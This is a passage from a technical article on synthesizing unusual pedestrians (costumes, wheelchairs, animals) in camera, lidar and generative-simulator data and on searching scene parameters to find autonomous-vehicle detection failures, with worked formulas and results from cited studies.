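Savkin and colleagues used these images to train a network that outlines people, and its average precision for people rose from 33.0% to 35.6%. However, the method could distort unusual actors, because the pedestrian discriminator learns what people look like from ordinary people in Cityscapes. The generator could, for example, make a carnival costume look more like a normal coat. A tester can check for this by comparing the costume before and after this step.

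DummyNet, the 2021 network by Vobecký and colleagues mentioned in the previous section, generates the person from a picture that specifies the appearance and 17 body points that specify the pose. A separate network estimates from the body points which pixels the person should cover. It gives each pixel a value M between 0 and 1, and the final image is

M × generated image + (1 − M) × background

For example, M might be 0.75 at the edge of a dark coat. If the coat has a brightness of 40 and the wall behind it 200, the blended pixel has a brightness of 80. Blending avoids the hard outline of a cut-out.

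The network draws the mask from the body points alone, and it was trained on ordinary photographs of people. It has no information about a dinosaur costume's tail or a wheelchair's wheels, so it is likely to cut them off. Vobecký and colleagues hoped that such images could eventually complement track tests with physical dummies, but their experiments used them to train detectors. For an actor with an unusual outline, a rendered 3D model is safer because it supplies its own mask.

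### Adding the actor to lidar data

If the vehicle also has lidar, the tester has to change the point cloud to match the image. Lidar measures along known directions, or rays, and the tester can calculate whether and where each ray would hit the actor. The nearer surface should produce the return. Take a child standing 30 metres away in front of a wall at 40 metres:

| Path of the ray | Recorded return | Distance to the child along the ray | Correct result |
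|---|---|---|---|
| Over the child's head | Wall, 40 m | No hit | Keep the wall point |
| To the child's chest | Wall, 40 m | 30 m | Remove the wall point and add one at 30 m |
| To a parked car that partly hides the child | Car, 22 m | 30 m | Keep the car point |
| To the child's shoulder, with only sky behind | None | 30 m | Add a point at 30 m |

Recordings often leave out rays that returned nothing, so the tester needs the lidar's scan pattern for the last case. If the lidar measures every 0.2 degrees horizontally and vertically, and the child's outline is roughly a rectangle 35 cm wide, about 38 rays hit her. The tester removes the road and wall points behind her and adds up to 38 new ones.

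The number may be lower because of ray drop, where a surface reflects too little light for the lidar to detect. But the wall point must be removed even if the child's dark jacket produces no new point, because the jacket still blocks the ray. Otherwise, the wall would be visible through her chest.

*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), the technical report on a generative simulator discussed below, credits an earlier simulator, NeuRAD, with modelling ray drop, the widening of each laser beam and the time a sensor takes to scan a scene. The widening matters at edges, where one part of a beam can hit the child and another the wall. Scan time matters for moving actors because, if the lidar completes ten scans per second, a child running at 2.8 metres per second moves 28 cm between scans. The simulator should place her where she would be at the moment each ray goes out, and do the same for the moment the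 camera takes its picture.

The camera and lidar also have different viewpoints. A roof-mounted lidar may measure a child's head over the bonnet of a parked car when the car hides the head from a lower camera. The tester therefore needs to calculate occlusion separately for each sensor from the same 3D scene, rather than reuse the camera's mask.

A test result means very little if the simulated camera and lidar data disagree. For example, the image might show a person in a dinosaur costume while the lidar measures the road behind them as if they weren't there. Software that combines both sensors may then discard the person as a reflection or a picture, which could be correct given those inputs. The reverse error, such as modelling a wheelchair as a solid block in the lidar data, could make detection too easy.

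### Adding an actor to a reconstructed street

A composited recording is suitable only for open-loop tests. Neural reconstruction partly removes this limit by learning a 3D scene from the recording, which the simulator can render from new positions. Radiance fields store the scene in a neural network that gives the colour and density at any position. To render a pixel, the program samples many positions along a line from the camera and combines them. Gaussian splatting instead represents the scene as a large collection of soft, coloured blobs, each with its own position, shape and opacity. The program projects them onto the image and blends them from front to back:

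colour = c₁α₁ + c₂α₂(1 − α₁) + c₃α₃(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) + …

In this formula, c is the colour of a blob and α is the fraction of the pixel it covers, with blobs ordered from nearest to farthest. If the asset also consists of blobs, the tester can add them to the scene and use the same formula to calculate occlusion. For example, if the blobs of a van in front of the child have an α close to 1, they hide the child almost completely.

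The same formula explains a common error. Reconstructions often contain faint leftover blobs in space that should be empty. A blob with an α of 0.4 in front of the child reduces her contribution to the pixels it covers by 40%, so the detector has to find her through a haze that wasn't on the real street.

To insert an actor, the tester usually:

1. reconstructs the street, keeping moving objects separate from the background;
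2. removes any recorded object that is in the way;
3. places the asset on the road with the right size and heading;
4. adjusts its lighting and adds its shadow;
5. renders the scene from wherever the ego vehicle drives.

Ljungbergh and colleagues explain why an actor taken from one reconstruction often looks wrong in another. The recording vehicle usually passes a road user on one side, so the other side is missing or distorted. The learned colours also include the light and shadows of the original street. These errors become visible if a tester turns the actor around or moves it into the shade.

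R3D2 therefore inserts a complete, generated 3D asset and uses an image-editing network to add lighting and shadows. To train that network, Ljungbergh and colleagues removed moving actors from about 300 reconstructed scenes and put generated versions in the same places. The network learned to turn each resulting image back into the original photograph.

They judged the result with the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much a set of images differs statistically from real ones. The distance fell from 30.0 to 10.6 in crops around the inserted actors, close to the 9.0 of the original reconstruction with its own actors. Pixel-by-pixel similarity, where higher is better, improved only from 19.4 to 20.5 decibels, while the original reconstruction reached 27.9. The inserted actors looked plausible but were not exact copies.

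These measurements come from ordinary road users reinserted in their original positions. A network trained on such examples may give a person in an inflatable costume the shadow of a normal adult, or make the costume itself look more normal. It can also slightly change the rest of the image. In paired scenes, the tester should therefore also run the network on the version with the ordinary walker, so that any such changes affect both versions.

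*MADrive* (2025), which replaces recorded cars with better 3D models, estimates the light arriving from all directions and recolours the new car to match. The Waymo recordings it uses do not cover the full surroundings, so a generative model fills in the missing part. Which side of the inserted car looks bright can therefore depend on how the model fills in the sky behind the camera. *Asset Harvester* inserts its pedestrians into streets reconstructed with NVIDIA's NuRec software, then runs another image-correction network to make shadows and brightness more consistent.

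Reconstruction also gets worse as the ego vehicle leaves the recorded route, because the camera view includes surfaces that the recording vehicle never captured. In NVIDIA's comparison, NuRec and OmniDreams produced similarly realistic video near the recorded route, but NuRec's quality dropped sharply farther away. Reconstruction is well suited to testing whether the vehicle brakes in its lane for an unusual pedestrian, but less so if the vehicle might swerve into a side street.

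### Painting unusual objects into street images

Generative image models need no 3D asset. In *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) used such a model to add unusual objects to real street images. They asked ChatGPT for a list of objects that would be out of place in a street, such as animals and household items. They then chose either an existing object to replace or an empty patch of road, and gave the image generator Stable Diffusion an enlarged crop of that area with the name of the new object. They pasted the edited crop back into the photograph.

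When prompted to replace a car with a penguin, the generator sometimes leaves the road empty or produces a slightly different car. Ilyas and colleagues ran Grounding DINO, a detector that accepts names of objects as text, with both "penguin" and "car" as options, because checking only that the area contains an object would miss the substituted car. If it detected a car, they restored the original image and label. If it detected nothing, they discarded the box. If it detected a penguin, they used the detector's tighter box as the label. Restoring cars alone made the number of unusual objects 11% lower than the number of attempts.

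This check works well for making training data, but it could bias a test. If Grounding DINO fails to find a realistic penguin, the check removes that image from the set, even though other detectors might miss the penguin too. For a test, a person should look at the rejected images before they are discarded.

The painted objects also have no reliable size. Ilyas and colleagues used fixed-size boxes at random positions on empty road. In the camera described earlier, an object that fills a 46-pixel box is 1.2 metres tall at 30 metres but 40 cm tall at 10 metres. This hardly matters for teaching a detector about unfamiliar objects, but it matters a great deal if a tester wants to know how far away the vehicle can detect a child.

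The painted objects were realistic enough to teach a detector something about real ones. On RoadObstacle, a set of real images with unusual objects on the road, a detector trained only on normal street objects found 142 of 557 obstacles. After training with painted objects, it found 474, but its false positives rose from 144 to 471. On RoadAnomaly, another set of real images, training with painted objects reduced the number of unusual objects found from 445 to 419 out of 731, but it also cut false positives from 6,772 to 1,222.

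These results are good evidence for using painted images as training data. But Ilyas and colleagues did not compare matching painted and real scenes, so a tester can't tell from the results whether a detector that misses a painted penguin would also miss a real one.

### Unfamiliar objects in OmniDreams

A closed-loop test needs video that responds to the vehicle, which a single painted photograph can't provide. World models generate such video step by step. NVIDIA's OmniDreams, released in 2026, starts from one real or edited camera image. For each following step, it uses a record of recent frames, what NVIDIA calls a world-scenario map, and a text prompt about conditions such as weather. The map contains fixed features, such as lane lines and signs, and a 3D box, or cuboid, for each road user. The simulator updates the map as the ego vehicle moves, and OmniDreams uses it to generate the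 next few camera frames.

NVIDIA found that simply painting an unusual actor, such as a moose, into the first image often produced visual errors and inconsistent movement. The map has no cuboid for the moose, so it does not give the animal's position, size or path. OmniDreams learned from recordings in which cuboids showed where the moving objects were. It therefore receives contradictory information at every later step, because the recent frames contain a moose while the map describes an empty road.

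To solve this, NVIDIA trained another version of the model, randomly removing the cuboids of moving objects from the map but leaving those of parked vehicles and other static objects. The training video still showed the moving objects, so the model had to learn to continue their movement from the first image, the recent frames and the surroundings. If a tester paints a moose into the first image, this version can keep it in the scene and make it move without a cuboid.

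NVIDIA shows examples of this but gives no success rate, so it is unclear how often an inserted object changes shape or disappears. The tester also loses some of the control a test needs. A cuboid lets the tester set the actor's position and know its true position in every frame. Without one, whether the moose crosses the road or walks away depends on the model, and the tester has to find it in the generated video before scoring a detection. It is also hard to repeat the same movement with an ordinary walker.

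The evidence that OmniDreams follows the map when cuboids are present is also limited. NVIDIA ran detectors on the generated video to check vehicles and lane lines, but not pedestrians. A tester would have to check separately whether a child's cuboid produces a child of the right size.

Another problem is that OmniDreams generates frames in chunks. The four-camera version produces 16 frames at a time, which is 0.53 seconds of video at 30 frames per second. The simulator has to fix the movement of the ego vehicle and all other actors before each chunk starts. If a child appears at the start of a chunk, the driving software can't change the vehicle's movement until the next one, by which time a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h has covered 7.4 metres. A tester who ignores this could blame the driving software for a delay caused by the simulator.

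### The Waymo World Model

Waymo, which operates robotaxis in several US cities, introduced a world model in February 2026. It adapted Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind trained on a large and varied collection of videos. Waymo argues that this training lets it simulate things its vehicles have never recorded. After additional training, the model can produce lidar data for Waymo's sensors as well as camera images.

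The announcement includes short simulations of an elephant, a lion, a Texas longhorn, a car-sized tumbleweed and a pedestrian in a T-rex costume. Engineers can control a simulation by changing the route of the ego vehicle, rearranging the road layout and other road users, or describing the scene in words. The model can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into the camera and lidar data that Waymo's sensors would have recorded.

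With a general video model, nobody has to model the T-rex costume, attach it to a skeleton and simulate its fabric, because the video model has presumably learned from other videos how such costumes look and move. The lidar data is harder to trust. Internet videos contain no lidar measurements, so the model has to infer the 3D shape and reflectivity of the inflatable costume from what it learned about other objects.

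The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes that Waymo published no benchmark results or independent evaluations with the announcement. Waymo also did not report whether its driving software detected the person in the costume, at what distance, or whether it braked. It did not say how many attempts it needed to get a usable scene. The videos show that the model can generate the scene, but not how often the driving software fails to detect the person.

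Waymo could check the simulated costume fairly cheaply by having a person wear a real one in front of a parked test vehicle and comparing the recorded images and lidar points with generated ones at the same distance. This would show whether the generated camera and lidar data are realistic for at least one very unusual pedestrian, though it would not test an elephant or a tornado.

### Timing a pedestrian who steps out

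Whichever method a tester uses, the actor has to appear at the right moment. If a child steps out from behind a parked van too early, even a slow response is enough, but if she steps out too late, no vehicle could stop in time. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* solves this problem by working backwards from the desired difficulty. It reconstructs scenes from nuScenes recordings, then adds a parked vehicle and a pedestrian who walks out from behind it.

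The difficulty is the time to collision when the pedestrian first becomes visible: how long the ego vehicle would take to reach the point where their paths cross if it kept the same speed. The tester chooses this time, d, and calculates

u<sub>visible</sub> = u<sub>crossing</sub> − L / 2 − v × d

t<sub>start</sub> = t<sub>visible</sub> − s / v<sub>p</sub>

The symbols have the following meanings:

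- u<sub>crossing</sub> is the crossing point's position along the vehicle's route.
- u<sub>visible</sub> is where the centre of the vehicle should be when the pedestrian becomes visible.
- L is the length of the vehicle and v is its planned speed.
- t<sub>visible</sub> is when the vehicle reaches u<sub>visible</sub>.
- s is how far the pedestrian walks before becoming visible, and v<sub>p</sub> is her walking speed.
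- t<sub>start</sub> is when she has to start walking.

Suppose the crossing point is 50 metres along the route. The vehicle is 4.7 metres long and approaches at 4 metres per second, the speed used in the paper, and the tester wants a time to collision of 1.5 seconds. The pedestrian should become visible when the vehicle's front bumper is 6 metres from the crossing point, which puts its centre at 50 − 2.35 − 6 = 41.65 metres. If the vehicle reaches that position after 8 seconds, and the pedestrian first walks 2.1 metres behind the van at 1.4 metres per second, she has to start 1.5 seconds earlier, at 6.5 seconds.

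The tester can also calculate how hard the vehicle would have to brake. The paper assumes that the vehicle travels 2 metres during a reaction time of half a second and stops 1 metre from the pedestrian. That leaves 3 metres for braking, so the required deceleration is 4² / (2 × 3), or about 2.7 m/s². With a time to collision of 1.1 seconds, the required deceleration rises to 5.7 m/s², which is hard braking but possible on a dry road.

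Correct timing is useless if the pedestrian is visible too soon or walks through a wall. The paper therefore rejects a scene unless it meets conditions such as these:

- The parked vehicle is at least as tall as the pedestrian, and most of it stands on the drivable road.
- The pedestrian stays hidden for at least 0.7 seconds before stepping out.
- Her path is free of obstacles and stays at least 2.5 metres from recorded moving vehicles.
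- Her estimated height in the image is at least 50 pixels when she becomes visible.
- Stopping in time requires a deceleration of no more than 8 m/s².

Only 226 of the 626 parked vehicles in the asset library passed a check for holes, fragments and large gaps underneath. Holes in the 3D model of a van would let the cameras detect the child through its side.

The 50-pixel minimum applies to her full height, even when only part of her is visible. The paper counts her as visible from the first frame in which she appears in any of three forward-facing cameras, when only a hand or a foot may be showing. It would be unfair to expect a detection in that frame. A tester could instead start timing when a fixed share of her body is visible, and should report which rule applies.

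Each scene has a paired version without the pedestrian. The parked vehicle and the ego vehicle's planned approach stay the same, so the camera images are identical until the pedestrian appears. If the driving software slows equally in both versions before then, it is reacting to the parked vehicle and has not detected anyone.

If the tester also makes a version with an ordinary walker for comparison, the start time may have to change. A wheelchair that extends 40 cm farther forward than a walker's leading foot becomes visible about 0.29 seconds earlier at the same speed, and the approaching vehicle covers more than a metre in that time. Unless the tester recalculates s for each actor, the wheelchair version will be an easier test than the walker version.

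In closed-loop tests, the driving software may not follow the planned speed. If the pedestrian starts at a fixed time, a fast vehicle may pass before she steps out. In the paper, she starts when the vehicle reaches a fixed position, which in the example puts its front bumper 12 metres from the crossing point. She appears 1.5 seconds later. A vehicle that continues at 4 metres per second is then 6 metres away and has the intended 1.5 seconds left. At 6 metres per second it is 3 metres away and has half a second left, and at 2 metres per second it is 9 metres away and has 4.5 seconds left. The same script can therefore be easy for one driving system and impossible for another, so a fair comparison needs the time to collision that each one faced.

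## Choosing which unusual actors to generate

A tester who can put any actor into any scene still has to decide which ones to render. It helps to write each scene as a vector, an ordered list of parameter values, such as

(wheelchair user, 30 m away, dark clothing, sun 15° above the horizon, legs hidden)

Some of these values are numbers and others are categories. In *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding*, Sorokin and Friedl (2026) map all values to a range from 0 to 1 so that one search program can handle them together. They also use rules to prevent meaningless vectors, such as one that gives the colour of a suitcase when there is no suitcase. They tested software that describes the people and objects inside a car, but the method would work for a street.

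A search can't find failures outside its parameters. If the vector has no entry for carried objects, the search will never generate a man with a ladder. Details that look minor can also affect detection. In *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation*, Agarwal, Sekar and Vemula (2026) rendered 200 construction scenes with different workers, keeping the cameras, lighting and positions the same. Replacing one set of upright human models with another raised the share of workers detected by about 17 percentage points. Putting the new models into poses taken from real images then lowered it by about 17 points. The detector had only 200 training images of construction workers, so a car's detector may be less sensitive to these changes. Even so, a tester who compares a kneeling figure from one asset library with a standing figure from another may mostly be measuring the difference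 between the libraries.

### Random and combinatorial sampling

The simplest way to choose vectors is to draw every value at random. If the detector misses the actor in a share p of all possible scenes, the probability that n random scenes include at least one miss is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

When p is 1%, 300 scenes give a 95% chance of at least one miss. When p is 0.1%, it takes about 3,000. Random sampling is therefore slow at finding rare failures, but it gives an unbiased estimate of p, which guided search does not. (This is a share of the parameter space. Real streets don't contain wheelchair users and walkers in equal numbers, so it says little about the share of real people the detector would miss.)

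Small random samples tend to clump, so a tester can use Latin hypercube sampling to spread them out. To choose 20 scenes in which a person leans between 0 and 90 degrees, the tester divides the range into 20 slices of 4.5 degrees and uses each slice once. The tester does the same for every other parameter and combines the slices at random.

Combinatorial testing suits parameters with a few distinct values. Many failures probably need two conditions at once, such as a costume and poor light, so the tester makes sure that every pair of values occurs in at least one test. With four parameters of three values each there are 81 possible scenes, but nine are enough to cover every pair:

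| Test | Actor | Light | Distance | Hidden part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wheelchair user | Noon | 15 m | None |
| 2 | Wheelchair user | Dusk | 30 m | Legs |
| 3 | Wheelchair user | Night | 60 m | Left side |
| 4 | Crouching child | Noon | 30 m | Left side |
| 5 | Crouching child | Dusk | 60 m | None |
| 6 | Crouching child | Night | 15 m | Legs |
| 7 | Person in costume | Noon | 60 m | Legs |
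| 8 | Person in costume | Dusk | 15 m | Left side |
| 9 | Person in costume | Night | 30 m | None |

Test 9 reveals the fault if the detector always misses people in costume at night, but all nine tests can pass if it misses them only when it is night and they are 60 metres away. Covering every combination of three values would take 27 tests. *Analysing experimental results*, a study of two automatic emergency braking systems, points out that the tester has to decide in advance how many interacting parameters to cover, although it is hard to know how many it takes to cause a crash.

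*M³-Test* (2026), a paper on testing models that answer questions about images, explains that the guarantee also depends on how the tester divides up the scene. In the table, "crouching child" is a single value, so the design must include a crouching child at dusk. If age and pose were separate parameters, that scene would combine three values, and a design that covers only pairs could omit it.

Combinatorial designs use a few fixed values, but distance and light vary continuously. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a common solution. The tester covers combinations of intervals, draws exact numbers at random from each interval, groups the resulting scenes and tests only the centre of each group. This last step can miss dangerous scenes, because a scene halfway between two dangerous ones may be safe.

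### Search guided by the detector's score

Guided search uses the results so far to choose the next scene. It needs a score that changes gradually, because a record of hits and misses doesn't show which hits were close to being misses. The detector's confidence is an obvious choice. A detector that reports any box with a confidence above 0.5 finds both a walker at 0.92 and a woman bending over a pram at 0.58, but the scene with the woman is the better starting point for finding a miss.

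Evolutionary search keeps a population of scenes, recombines the most difficult ones and makes small random changes. A simple version looks like this:

```
scenes = 20 valid scenes chosen at random
render each scene and record the detector's confidence in the actor
archive = scenes

repeat until the archive holds 400 scenes:
    children = empty list
    repeat until there are 20 children:
        pick two parents from scenes, favouring low confidence
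        child = a mixture of the parents' parameter values
        change a few of the child's values slightly
        if child is valid and new, add it to children
    render each child and record the detector's confidence in the actor
    add the children to the archive
    scenes = the 20 with the lowest confidence among scenes and children

return all scenes in the archive where the detector missed the actor
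```

"Confidence in the actor" means the highest confidence of any box that matches the actor, or zero if no box does. Suppose the detector finds a crouching man at noon with confidence 0.64 and an upright woman at dusk with confidence 0.71. Mixing their vectors can produce a crouching man at dusk, whom the detector may miss.

On its own, this program tends to fill its population with near copies of one difficult scene. Sorokin and Friedl therefore add a second score that rewards differences from earlier scenes. The score adds 1 for each categorical property that differs. For each numerical property, it adds the difference divided by that property's full range. If two scenes differ only in clothing and in lean, with leans of 10 and 55 degrees out of a possible 90, they are 1.5 apart.

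The approach predates today's detectors. In *Testing Vision-Based Control Systems Using Learnable Evolutionary Algorithms*, Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues (2018) combined evolutionary search with machine learning that identified the critical regions of the parameter space. On an industrial automotive system, their method found 78% more distinct critical scenarios than a baseline evolutionary search.

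Bayesian search instead fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the confidence scores so far. The model predicts a score for every untested vector, with an uncertainty. The program then picks a vector whose predicted score is low, or whose uncertainty is large enough that the actual score could be low. Bayesian search needs relatively few tests when there are few parameters, and it can still work when the simulator gives slightly different results each time.

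### Finding the boundary between detected and missed

Sometimes it is more useful to know how far an actor can change before the detector loses it. Suppose a tester leans a standing woman sideways until she lies on the road at 90 degrees. The detector finds her at 0 degrees and misses her at 90. Bisection tests the middle of the remaining range each time and discards one half. If the true threshold is 52.3 degrees, it proceeds as follows:

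| Test | Angle | Result | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.0° | Detected | 45.0° to 90.0° |
| 2 | 67.5° | Missed | 45.0° to 67.5° |
| 3 | 56.3° | Missed | 45.0° to 56.3° |
| 4 | 50.6° | Detected | 50.6° to 56.3° |
| 5 | 53.4° | Missed | 50.6° to 53.4° |
| 6 | 52.0° | Detected | 52.0° to 53.4° |
| 7 | 52.7° | Missed | 52.0° to 52.7° |

Seven tests by bisection narrow a 90-degree range of leaning angles to 90 / 2<sup>7</sup>, or 0.7 degrees, whereas checking every whole degree would take about 90 tests. Bisection is reliable only if detection gets steadily worse as the angle increases. If the detector also misses the pedestrian between 20 and 30 degrees, perhaps because her outline lines up with a sloping railing, bisection never tests that range. The tester would report a threshold of 52 degrees and wrongly assume that the detector finds her at every smaller angle.

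Detection probably does not worsen steadily as poses become more unusual. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) tested pedestrian detectors on real images and found that they missed people standing with their legs together, an ordinary pose at a crossing, significantly more often than people with open legs or bent knees.

A safer procedure is to test every 10 degrees first and then bisect each interval where the result changes. Four more tests narrow a 10-degree interval to about 0.6 degrees. Testing every 10 degrees would catch the misses between 20 and 30 degrees, but not a narrower band between 22 and 28. Close to a threshold, the tester should repeat each test, since a little sensor noise can move the confidence from 0.51 to 0.49.

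A threshold may also hold only for one spot on the road. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) painted robots into street images at random positions and ran the text-prompted detector Grounding DINO with the prompt "object on the street". The misses clustered in places that differed from image to image, and position seemed to matter more than the kind of object. So it makes sense to repeat the bisection at several positions and report the spread of thresholds.

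Closed-loop tests also have a boundary, between a near miss and a collision. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes Foresee, a program that finds near-failures in simulations that ended safely, goes back to those moments and changes the situation slightly. Many of the changed versions ended in failure. A tester could do the same with a simulation in which the vehicle narrowly avoided a child.

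### The 2017 imposter experiment

In their 2017 work on unusual pedestrians, Huang and Ramanan looked for rendered scenes that a separate network classified as real photographs of people in danger, rather than scenes that a pedestrian detector missed.

Huang and Ramanan began by collecting 951 images. They searched Google Images and Baidu Images for phrases such as "pedestrian fall" and "dangerous bike rider", and added some pictures from an existing dataset of human poses. The images show children running in the road, people tripping, motorcyclists doing risky manoeuvres and pedestrians looking at their phones as they cross. They drew boxes around the people by hand and used half the images for training and half for testing.

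They then rendered synthetic scenes in Unity, a commercial game engine, choosing parameters at random within these limits:

- Each image had four to eight people, drawn from 20 models of men, women, cyclists and skateboarders.
- Each model's pose came from a random moment in one of its animations, which included jumping, running, talking and cheering.
- The models could turn by up to 180 degrees either way about one axis and up to 90 degrees either way about the other two.
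- The background was one of 1,726 flat photographs.
- The light's intensity ranged from 0.5 to 2, and its direction varied by up to 45 degrees either way about two axes.
- No two models could overlap by more than 20%.

The limits allow some very odd scenes, since a cheering man can be horizontal in front of a photograph of a street. To choose the more realistic ones, Huang and Ramanan adapted the adversarial training described earlier. Their generator was the game engine, which stayed fixed, and only the selection of scene vectors changed. The objective is

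min<sub>I</sub> max<sub>D</sub> V(D, I)

V(D, I) = average of log D(x) over real images + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over scene vectors in I

In this formula, x is a real image, z is a scene vector and G(z) is the image that Unity renders from z. D is the discriminator, which outputs the probability that an image is real. I is the selected set of scene vectors. Training the discriminator maximizes V, and choosing the set minimizes it.

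For example, suppose the discriminator assigns real photographs a 0.9 probability of being real and ordinary renderings 0.1. With natural logarithms, V is log 0.9 + log 0.9, or about −0.21. If a smaller set of renderings gets 0.6, V falls to log 0.9 + log 0.4, or about −1.02. The objective therefore favours the smaller set. Huang and Ramanan called the selected renderings "adversarial imposters".

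In practice they ran only one round of the contest. They trained the discriminator on 500 real images and 1,000 random renderings, then rendered another 8,000 scenes and kept those with the highest predicted probability of being real. They judged about 200 of the 8,000 (2.5%) to be reasonable imposters. The best training results came from a set of about 500, so that set must have included some less convincing images.

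They tried five ways of training the same detector and tested each on real images that they had kept out of training. The miss rates below are for 0.1 false positives per image:

| Training recipe | Miss rate, IoU at least 0.5 | Miss rate, IoU at least 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images only | 83.49% | 95.18% |
| Real images only | 72.39% | 93.70% |
| Synthetic, then real | 48.45% | 77.14% |
| Synthetic, then real and imposters together | 45.97% | 74.94% |
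| Synthetic, then real and imposters together, then real | 42.47% | 73.70% |

Training on ordinary synthetic images before real ones cut the miss rate by 24 points compared with real images alone, which was most of the improvement. Imposters and the extra round of real images cut it by another 6 points. The test set had fewer than 500 images, so the smaller differences are fairly uncertain. Even the best detector missed more than four people in ten, and Huang and Ramanan reported that it did poorly on Caltech, a standard dataset of ordinary pedestrians.

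### Ranking detectors on synthetic images

Huang and Ramanan also used imposters as a test set. They found that detectors ranked in the same order on synthetic images as on real ones, and suggested that synthetic images could be used to evaluate detectors in rare situations. If the rankings generally matched, developers could compare two versions of their software without collecting hundreds of real images of people falling over in the road.

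The comparison involved at most seven detectors. Huang and Ramanan's poster lists their miss rates on the real images as 95.94%, 89.69%, 73.07%, 71.64%, 58.82%, 54.52% and 42.47%. With seven detectors, the chance of getting the same order by luck is only 1 in 5,040, so the agreement is probably real. It isn't very surprising, though, because the detectors ranged from older methods with hand-designed features to neural networks, and almost any test with people in it would put most of them in that order. A developer usually wants to compare two versions whose miss rates are a few points apart, and a correct ranking of such different detectors is weak evidence that a test with imposters could show which version is better.

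The winning detector was also the only one trained on Unity images and imposters, while the others had trained on Caltech. It might have won the synthetic test partly because it had trained on renderings in the same style. Its win on real photographs shows that it had learned something useful, but the synthetic test can't show how much of its lead came from that rather than from familiarity with Unity. A comparison of the other six detectors is fairer.

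If detectors rank in the same order on real and synthetic images, the ranking also doesn't show which people they miss. Two detectors could do worse than a third on both kinds of image, one because it misses children and the other because it misses cyclists. Anyone choosing actors for a test needs separate results for each kind of person.

The selection method is also likely to exclude the strangest imposters, leaving a moderately unusual set. The discriminator learned what unusual pedestrians look like from 500 photographs, so it could reject people who are unlike anyone in them. This helps remove a man who floats sideways above the road, but it would also tend to remove a person in an inflatable dinosaur costume, whom a car might encounter.

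Agarwal and colleagues found a similar effect in a filter for real images. Their program estimated the positions of workers' joints on construction sites and discarded workers when those estimates were too uncertain. The filter accepted kneeling, squatting and deeply bent workers at only 0.26 to 0.66 times the rate of other workers across the four methods used to identify those poses. They had not checked the rejected images by hand, and their filter measured uncertainty about joints rather than realism.

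### Searches from 2025 and 2026

Recent work on pedestrians mostly varies timing and movement. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware Mini, an open-source driving system, on a straight road with one pedestrian crossing. The search varied the vehicle's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the distance at which she started to walk. A test counted as a failure if the moving vehicle came within 1 metre of her.

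They compared four ways of running the same evolutionary search. One used only a detailed simulator and another only a simplified one. A third skipped the detailed simulation when a statistical model could predict the result with enough certainty. The fourth, SimFusion, used the simplified simulator only when it expected both simulators to agree. The table shows averages over six runs of three hours each, and the detailed simulator confirmed all the failures:

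| Search | Scenes tried | Failures | Failure groups reached | Evenness (entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified simulator only | 663 | 17 | 23% | 64% |
| Detailed simulator only | 360 | 76 | 60% | 80% |
| Statistical prediction | 310 | 164 | 11% | 91% |
| SimFusion | 410 | 247 | 94% | 43% |

The last two columns show how varied the failures were, because 247 failures in a space of three parameters are unlikely to be 247 separate problems. Sorokin and colleagues grouped similar failures by measurements such as the vehicle's maximum speed and its smallest distance from the pedestrian. They calculated how many of the groups each search reached and how evenly its failures were spread among them. If 100 failures fall into four groups of 25, the evenness is 100%. If 97 are in one group and the other three groups have one each, the search has still reached every group, but the evenness is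 only 12%.

SimFusion found failures in nearly every group, but many of its failures were in just a few groups. The search with statistical predictions found more than twice as many failures as the detailed simulator alone, but in far fewer groups. These percentages are partly circular, because the groups came from the pooled failures of all four searches, so a search with many failures has more influence on what counts as a group.

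Sorokin and Friedl's tests of in-car software show even more clearly that finding more failures need not mean finding more kinds of failure. On one BMW prototype, guided search tried about 607 scenes per run and 61.7% of them produced failures, compared with 30.0% of about 570 random scenes. But the two methods reached nearly the same share of the failure groups, 97.5% for guided search and 95.4% for random sampling. Guided search had a large advantage with some models when the task was to write a free description of the scene. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, it reached 86% of the groups, compared with 24% for random sampling.

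*Dynasto* (2026), which searches for unsafe driving decisions in general, grouped about 200 different failures into roughly 12 patterns for each system it tested. Choosing the starting conditions by evolutionary search revealed slightly more patterns than choosing them at random, but the difference was not statistically significant. A developer who can investigate only a dozen problems might do just as well with random starting conditions.

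Wang, Dogar and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model for autonomous vehicle control*, varied the person as well as the timing. They randomly drew 100 pedestrians from a model of human road-crossing in which each pedestrian has their own perception, decision-making and movement. For each one, they used Bayesian search to look for the most dangerous moment to introduce the pedestrian, from 6 to 18 seconds before the vehicle would reach the crossing point. They allowed 60 iterations per pedestrian, or at least 6,000 simulations in total.

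The search minimised the time between one road user leaving the crossing point and the other arriving. This gap fell below the safety limit of 1.5 seconds for eight of the 100 pedestrians. Those eight were not in danger in every run, because the model's decisions vary. The worst of 60 variable results overstates the usual danger, so a tester should rerun each failure several times before deciding how serious it is.

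These pedestrians are unusual in how they make decisions and walk. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Sorokin and colleagues searched over wheelchairs, costumes, crouching or other differences in appearance. The same programs could search over these too, but the numbers above don't show how many distinct failures that would find.

### Hard scenes and plausible scenes

A program that searches only for low detection confidence will exploit any flaw in the simulation. A man whose legs have sunk into the asphalt is hard to detect, and so is a woman standing behind a leftover blob in a neural reconstruction. In closed-loop tests, the equivalent is a pedestrian who throws herself in front of a car that can no longer stop. A more effective search will find more of these useless failures. Patterns designed to deceive a detector are a security problem and need a different kind of test.

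One remedy is to reject impossible scenes before rendering them, using the limits on joints, collisions and required braking from the previous sections. These limits work best when possible and impossible scenes are clearly distinct. A search may still produce many scenes close to the limits, so its results are worth checking by hand for large numbers of people with every joint bent to its limit.

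Plausibility is often a matter of degree, and then a penalty works better. The search minimises

detector confidence + λ × implausibility

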